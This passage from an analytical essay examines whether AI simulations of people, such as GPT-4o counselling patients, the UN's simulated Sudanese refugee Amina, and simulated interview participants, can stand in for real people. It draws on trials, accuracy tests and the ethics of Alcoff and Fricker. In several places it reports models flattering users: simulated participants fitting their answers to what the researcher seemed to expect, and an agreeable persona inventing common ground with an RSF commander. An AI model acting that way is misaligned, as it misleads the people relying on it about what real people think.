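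If role-play reveals unequal treatment, developers still have to change the model and then check whether the people affected are better served. Kaur and colleagues say that their simulated questions cannot replace human participants, and that real users must take part in both training and evaluation. In a similar test for benefit claims, developers could ask an assistant the same question about appeals in the words of a blind claimant, his sister and a welfare lawyer, then compare the answers.

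### What novice counsellors learned from AI patients

Experiments with human trainees help show what people can learn from practising with a simulated person. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 94 novice counsellors exchanged text messages with patients played by GPT-4o. Experienced counsellors helped write the patients and gave them difficult habits, such as doubting encouragement and resisting advice.

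Every trainee had a ten-minute conversation with one patient, practised for 20 minutes with another, and had a final ten-minute conversation with a third. During the practice, half of them could read feedback on each message they had sent. A separate model, trained on experts' comments on counselling conversations, wrote the feedback, which pointed out strengths and weaknesses and suggested other wordings.

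Other trained programs then classified the trainees' messages in the first and last conversations. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of messages that showed each feature. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Feature of the trainees' messages | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Good use of empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 |
| Reflecting back what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7* |
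| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6* |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 |

Empathy fell among trainees who only practised. The two groups differed by 15 points, or 0.72 of a standard deviation, which is a large difference and the only statistically significant one between them.

Louie and colleagues attribute the results to the patients' behaviour. The patients resisted suggestions, so trainees in both groups learned to make fewer bad ones. But the patients responded similarly whether or not a trainee was empathetic, so trainees without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. The patient in the last conversation was also less open about her feelings, which may account for part of the fall. This cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because both talked to the same patient.

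The trainees had found the AI patients very convincing, rating their authenticity at 6.1 to 6.3 out of 7 on average. Trainees can therefore learn the wrong lesson from a highly plausible patient if it does not react to the things that matter to real patients. Another fault, according to one participant, was that the AI patient kept politely refusing a suggestion, whereas most real people would eventually agree just to end the discussion.

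Those who only practised also became more confident in their ability to listen and explore a patient's feelings, although their empathy declined. The people who imagined a day in their partner's life were similarly overconfident.

The trial has important limits as evidence about how real people are treated. The trainees' last conversation was with another AI patient, and the programs that scored their messages made a fair number of mistakes. Every trainee used AI patients, so the trial cannot show how this practice compares with ordinary teaching. It suggests that much of the learning came from the experts whose comments shaped the feedback. Trainees who saw more examples of empathetic wording in their feedback used more empathy later.

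The result makes the circularity objection to RLVER more serious. Trainees dropped a valuable habit that their simulated patients did not reward. A model in training depends even more on the simulation, because it has no friends or clients elsewhere to show it how people respond to empathy.

### Spending a day as somebody else

Other projects have the human learner, instead of the model, play the person to be understood. In *A Day in Their Shoes*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to run interactive stories about four jobs that carry some stigma or danger: janitor, caregiver, police officer and firefighter. The reader spends a day in the job, decides what to do when problems arise, and sees what follows. A caregiver might face several demands at once, then go home to a family who do not appreciate how hard the day has been. The researchers revised their instructions to GPT-4o in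 response to reviews of the stories by people who did these jobs.

One hundred people in China took part, 25 for each job. Afterwards they reported knowing more about most aspects of the work, and they scored highly on questionnaires about empathy and closeness to the workers. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers measured empathy for the workers only after the story, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the story changed it. The researchers also did not follow up to see whether participants treated workers in these jobs differently.

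In interviews, participants described learning facts. One had thought that firefighters only put out fires, and another had not realised how much janitors have to negotiate with passers-by. They might have learned the same things from a short article by a firefighter or janitor, which would also have been more reliable than GPT-4o. Several praised the summary and questions at the end of the story, and one said that many details would have been lost without them. One participant warned that dwelling on the dangers of firefighting could strengthen stereotypes about it.

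Playing a character may not be the best way to use such a simulation. Sweeney's *How AI might shape LGBTQIA+ advocacy* describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with AI-generated scenes about coming out at work. Some participants played a character, while others watched and directed the scene. Empathy rose significantly among those who watched and directed, but not among those who played a character. A significant change in only one group does not prove that the groups differed, and the results are self-reported. Still, they do not support the idea that people learn more about someone by playing that person.

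## Whether a simulation may speak for the people it portrays

Suppose developers built a simulation that correctly predicted every answer the blind claimant would give. The benefits office, which is redesigning its appeal form, asks the simulation 40 questions. It uses the answers to label the three buttons, and the claimant never finds out.

The simulation has done the man some good, since he now has a better form and did not have to give up an afternoon for it. But the officials chose the questions. If they had met him, he might have asked why cooking a meal counts against people, and refused to discuss buttons until somebody told him. A good enough simulation would predict this refusal too, but the officials could then reword the question or close the program. They could not stop the real man from walking out and writing to a newspaper. The simulation might also predict correctly that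 he would accept a smaller payment to end the dispute, but he would not have accepted it yet, and nobody could fairly hold him to it. In a real conversation, he would also have learned that the office was changing the form. He might then have told other claimants and come back a month later with a different opinion.

Describing people accurately is therefore separate from having the authority to speak for them. Someone has that authority if the people represented have given permission, can withdraw it, and can hold the speaker accountable. An opinion poll that predicted an election perfectly would not put anyone in office. A union representative may misjudge what the members want and still be entitled to negotiate for them, because they elected her and can vote her out.

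*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals to replace human participants in research and development with AI. The reasons given include speed or scale (14 proposals), cost (8), diversity of the data (8) and protecting participants from harm (6). Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome technical faults, such as false statements and out-of-date attitudes, but argue that this would not restore the participants' share of power. Real participants can withhold information, drop out, complain or resist, and replacing them hands much of that power to the developers.

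### Amina, a simulated refugee

In 2025 a think tank within the United Nations tried simulating a real population. The simulation's main character, Amina, is a middle-aged woman who lives in the Metche refugee camp in Chad after fleeing the war in Sudan. According to *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), the aim was for aid workers to ask about refugees' experiences and needs and get replies close to those of real refugees. Mediators can practise negotiating with a second character, Abdalla, who commands a unit of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of these refugees fled.

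Users talk to a video avatar run by an OpenAI model, which People of Color in Tech (2025) identifies as GPT-4o mini. Before each reply, software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant parts to the model. Amina's collection contained several dozen surveys, reports and articles from UN agencies, charities and researchers, and about as many cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums. Albrecht writes that an "anthropologist agent", a program meant to find and organise sources as a fieldworker would, assembled the collection by itself. Ali Madad, who builds similar systems and wrote about the project's launch workshop in *Ask Amina* (2025), says nothing so autonomous was on show. Albrecht does not report that any refugees chose or checked the documents.

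The team tested Amina with 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the collection. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among the people surveyed. Amina got 16 right, or 80%, and missed these four:

| Question | Most common real answer | Amina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Yes (over 80%) | Has no diagnosis |
| Are you vaccinated for measles? | Yes (96.4%) | Not sure |
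| Have you received an education? | No (77% of women) | Yes |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | No (54% of households) | Yes |

The score is only weak evidence that a model with suitable documents can report the most common circumstances of a population that agencies have already studied. Someone who knew nothing about Chad could have got ten of the twelve yes-or-no questions right by always answering yes, whereas Amina got eight. Some questions also overlapped, since two asked whether most of the refugees are women and children, and three were about food aid. The team did not report asking the model the same questions without its documents, so it is unclear how much the documents helped.

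Seven questions came from surveys published in 2021. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, Amina tells a reporter that she fled in June 2023, so those surveys describe refugees who arrived before her war began. Three of the four misses were on those seven questions. The score may therefore understate Amina's accuracy in some ways and overstate it in others.

A more serious fault is that the scoring rule gives full marks only to someone who matches the majority on everything, so it rewards simulations that leave out differences among the people they portray. Nearly a quarter of the women surveyed had received an education, and any of them would have lost a mark for saying so. Similarly, 53% of households said that relatives could not join them because they risked arbitrary arrest. A simulation that always gives this reason scores perfectly on this question but leaves out the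 other 47% of households.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) separates three things that a fuller test would measure: whether a model can guess one person's answer, whether it reproduces the spread of answers in a group, and whether it treats identity as destiny. The last uses a statistic called η², the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their answer and 1 if it tells you everything. The researchers then calculate

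Δη² = η² (model) − η² (people)

A positive result means group membership matters more among simulated people than among real ones. Amina's test measured none of these things, because it compared one invented woman with a majority.

### What the workshop participants objected to

The team showed Amina to aid workers, mediators and academics in May 2025, and many of their objections would have applied even if the avatar had scored 100%. Madad reports that Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones can speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University said that letting one voice stand in for millions "is not participation—it's misrepresentation". Someone asked in the meeting chat whether agencies whose reports had shaped the avatars were "just talking to ourselves".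 *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that some participants feared the avatars would "sanitize or downplay real human suffering".

A conversation between the two characters gives some support to that fear. When the team asked what would make life better in the region, Amina listed food, clean water, healthcare and schools, and Abdalla agreed with all of it. Amina called it "encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes", but added that he should act on his words. Human Rights Watch has accused the RSF of crimes against humanity. Albrecht sees surprising agreement and possible common ground in the exchange. But the Assistant persona tends to be agreeable, so the conversation is poor evidence of what a refugee would say to such a man. A mediator who relied on it might report that refugees were open to compromise when no refugee had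 said so.

Albrecht concludes that such characters should complement rather than replace contact with real people, and that agencies should invest as much in governing them as in building them. Liselott Hitz, who led the research on the characters, told the workshop that Amina was a demonstration, not a product. In places, the working paper goes further, saying that simulated surveys could replace older methods where the risks are high and that Amina's quick replies could help persuade donors whom to help first. If donors relied on those replies, refugees might lose funding because of an answer that none of them had given.

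### Alcoff on speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She gives the example of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. Cameron agreed when a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were disempowering Native authors, an objection that would hold even if her accounts were accurate.

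Alcoff doesn't conclude that outsiders should keep quiet, because refusing to speak can be a way of avoiding responsibility. In another of her examples, a white theorist was due to lecture on a debate that feminist and postcolonial thinkers had started. He announced that as a white man he did not feel qualified to speak for them and talked about architecture instead, disappointing an audience that included many women and members of oppressed minorities. Alcoff asks people who want to speak for others to examine their motives, consider how their own position affects what their words mean, accept responsibility for what they say, and look at the likely effects.

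Amina does badly on responsibility because, while Cameron could listen to the Native writers and step aside, a refugee who objects to something Amina has said can get only another generated reply. Any responsibility has to rest with the people who built the system and those who act on its answers. The likely effects are also a concern, because a busy official may find it easier to open a website than to telephone the camp, and refugees' own organisations would then lose a listener.

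NeuroDivSim, the design tool mentioned earlier, avoids part of the problem by not speaking as a neurodivergent person. Alcoff would probably regard this as only a partial solution, since she thinks it is hard to speak about people without speaking for them to some extent. A designer may act on "these users need shorter instructions" just as readily as on "I need shorter instructions".

### Fricker on being wronged as a knower

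*Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) examines how people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. An official who dismisses the blind man's account of his burns because "claimants always exaggerate" commits this kind of injustice.

A simulation could make such treatment more common. Albrecht's working paper suggests that simulated answers might help agencies "double check what seem like improbable or inauthentic responses" in real surveys. Suppose a woman in the camp says she has never borrowed money, while Amina reports having borrowed. Staff might doubt the woman, although 42% of the people surveyed had not borrowed either. An honest mistake about evidence is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because it involves no prejudice. But if the model's answer came from outsiders' stereotypes,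 the staff would be acting on a prejudice without knowing it.

Fricker also says that if prejudice against a group is strong enough, others may not ask for its members' opinions at all, which she calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. She borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and a source of information, from which they can work things out, as they can work out a tree's age from its rings. The officials with the perfect simulation treat the blind man rather like the tree. Using someone as a source is not wrong in itself, and doctors do it when they test a patient's blood, but the blind man would have good reason to object if the office never treated him as anything else.

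According to MIT's *Epistemic Injustice* (2014), hermeneutical injustice occurs when a marginalised person's experience is less intelligible, to that person or to others, because the community lacks the means to interpret it. Fricker's best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before it had a name. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, points out that the missing concepts are those shared between communities. A marginalised group may already have its own word for something that outsiders cannot name.

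Blind claimants on a forum might, for instance, use "the kettle test" to describe officials treating the ability to make tea as proof that nothing is wrong. A model that had learned the phrase could explain it to an official, which would help fill the gap in the official's understanding. The same model might instead have the claimant it plays use the office's vocabulary and talk about his "level of independence". Davis also warns that when a group's ideas spread, the people who developed them may not get credit or benefit from them.

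### Researchers who interviewed simulated participants

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 experienced interviewers try simulated participants. Each chose one of their own recent studies, described a participant to GPT-4 Turbo, and put their original questions to the simulation. Many were surprised at first by how well the replies matched what real people had told them. For example, simulated care home residents complained, as real residents do, of having little say over their daily routines.

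After a few more questions, the researchers noticed that the simulations rarely objected to anything. One researcher had assumed that ride-sharing apps gave drivers too little information, until some real drivers told her they got all they needed. She found that the model, by contrast, tended to fit its answers to what she seemed to expect. Another researcher remembered a gig worker who clearly knew more than he was comfortable saying. Nothing similar restrains a model, which may repeat what workers told one another on a forum without expecting researchers to read it. Some real participants had also come because they wanted somebody to hear them, and simulating them cannot give them that.

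Developers could train simulated people to be more argumentative, and today's models may already be better at arguing. But the researcher would still decide how much disagreement to allow, and could rerun the interview if the first version was inconvenient. One interviewer said that when she recruits real people, she can't order immigrants from Ghana in their mid-thirties, and that someone who specifies exactly whom to talk to is unlikely to learn much.

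The replies also combined points of view that one real person would not usually hold. For example, a simulated employee praised workplace software for benefits that its sellers describe to managers but that workers don't necessarily experience.

Agnew and colleagues illustrate a further difficulty by imagining an alien that wanders into a laboratory, nudges the mouse, and registers a 2 on a scale of preference between two websites. The researcher can't add this to the data, because she has no reason to think the alien preferred anything. With human participants, she assumes that in their place she would press the same button for much the same reason. It is doubtful that she can assume this about a model.

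The 19 interviewers were a small sample, mostly academics, with a professional interest in the value of interviewing. They disagreed about what simulations are good for. Some would use them to train students, try out questions, or prepare for dealing with hate groups they felt unsafe meeting.

### Measuring the risk of epistemic harm

Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, tried to put numbers on part of this problem. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared how 193 people and five open-source models rated 50 groups, each defined by a combination of identities. They measured the gap between the two sets of ratings with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which somebody would have to move the ratings in one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of the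 same size, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

W = (1/n) × Σ |hᵢ − mᵢ|

where hᵢ is a person's rating, mᵢ is the model's rating in the same position, and n is the number of ratings in each set. If four people answer 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a model answers 2, 3, 3 and 4, the distance is 0.5.

The average distance between people and models was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, calculated from the human ratings alone. The models were more negative than people about marginalised groups, such as transgender women, and more positive about privileged ones, such as White heterosexual men. A second measure, the Fidelity Parity Ratio, compares a model's fidelity across groups. Khan and colleagues set the threshold for acceptable equality at four fifths, and all five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

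The people in this study rated groups rather than describing their own lives, so a model could have matched them perfectly by copying their prejudices. The results show that using models in place of people would distort research on stereotypes, and would do so more for some groups than for others. A model with a perfect ratio would remove that inequality, but researchers who used it would still be relying on simulated answers instead of asking people.

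### When asking people does harm

Consulting people directly also has drawbacks. An interview can make a refugee relive an attack, and travelling to a conflict zone can put the interviewer in danger. Albrecht gives the example of the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when in-person surveys were dangerous and impractical. One proposal that Agnew and colleagues reviewed would use simulations to study what to say to someone who is suicidal, because experimenting on real people in that state would be unethical. A blind person who has already answered many questionnaires about blindness might also be glad not to fill in another.

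Real people's answers have faults too. Refugees may tell an official who controls the food supply whatever seems likely to help, and untrained interpreters may change what the refugees say. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports other arguments for simulation, including that it could provide data on small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups, and that simulated respondents do not get tired. UNHCR suggests that such tools, if they worked well, could help its teams fill gaps in surveys and ask fewer and better questions.

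These are good reasons to use a simulation before consulting people. A benefits office could use a simulated claimant to find unlabelled buttons, then ask blind people about problems the simulation missed. Researchers who work this way use simulations to choose which ideas to test on people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives this approach some support. In an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of political headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* likewise recommends models for role-play and testing hypotheses quickly, as long as researchers check the output against human data.

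The defence is weaker where agencies cannot reach anyone. Albrecht argues that simulated answers may then be better than none, but nobody can check them in these cases. Without Amina, an agency would still have the reports in her collection, and it may be able to contact refugees' organisations or relatives abroad. A reader can at least learn from the reports when people answered and how many did, which is easy to forget to ask when the reply is fluent and in the first person.

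### Who could approve a portrayal

An actress can license her own likeness for an AI persona, but she cannot give permission on behalf of the group it portrays. In November 2026 the Seattle company Nuance Labs introduced Emma, an AI persona that looks like a Black woman and talks with users by video. According to Black Enterprise's *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar ‘Emma’ Digital Blackface* (2026), an actress licensed her face and voice to the company and worked with its developers. Critics accused the company of reinforcing stereotypes and making money from Black women's identity, and pointed out that none of the staff in its introductory video were Black. Nuance Labs says that Emma has a distinct personality and always identifies her as an AI. Unlike Amina, Emma was not built to report what a group thinks, so the complaint about making money from Black women's identity does not depend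 on how accurately she represents them.

Albrecht proposes giving communities formal power over their portrayals. Refugee-led organisations from Darfur would review Amina and could approve, modify or reject her. Users could ask which documents a reply was based on. Amina would then have some authority, as a union representative does, because the people concerned had granted it and could take it back.

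This would be hard to arrange. UNHCR staff and disability advocates at the workshop asked who would get to approve Amina's voice, and what would happen if the community disagreed. An organisation may represent some refugees well and ignore others. Its approval would also cover only the answers it had seen. Amina produces new ones in every conversation, so reviewers would need access to later conversations and the power to shut the system down. Kapania and colleagues warn that reading false versions of one's own experience takes time and can be distressing.

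A right to reject a portrayal also means little if the agency can ignore the rejection. *The 'UNFAIR' refugee agency*, by Rees, Ibreck and Weslety, reports that refugees in cities increasingly stage sit-ins outside UNHCR offices because they have no better way to hold the agency to account. Agnew and colleagues would first ask the people concerned whether they want to give up their part in the work at all.
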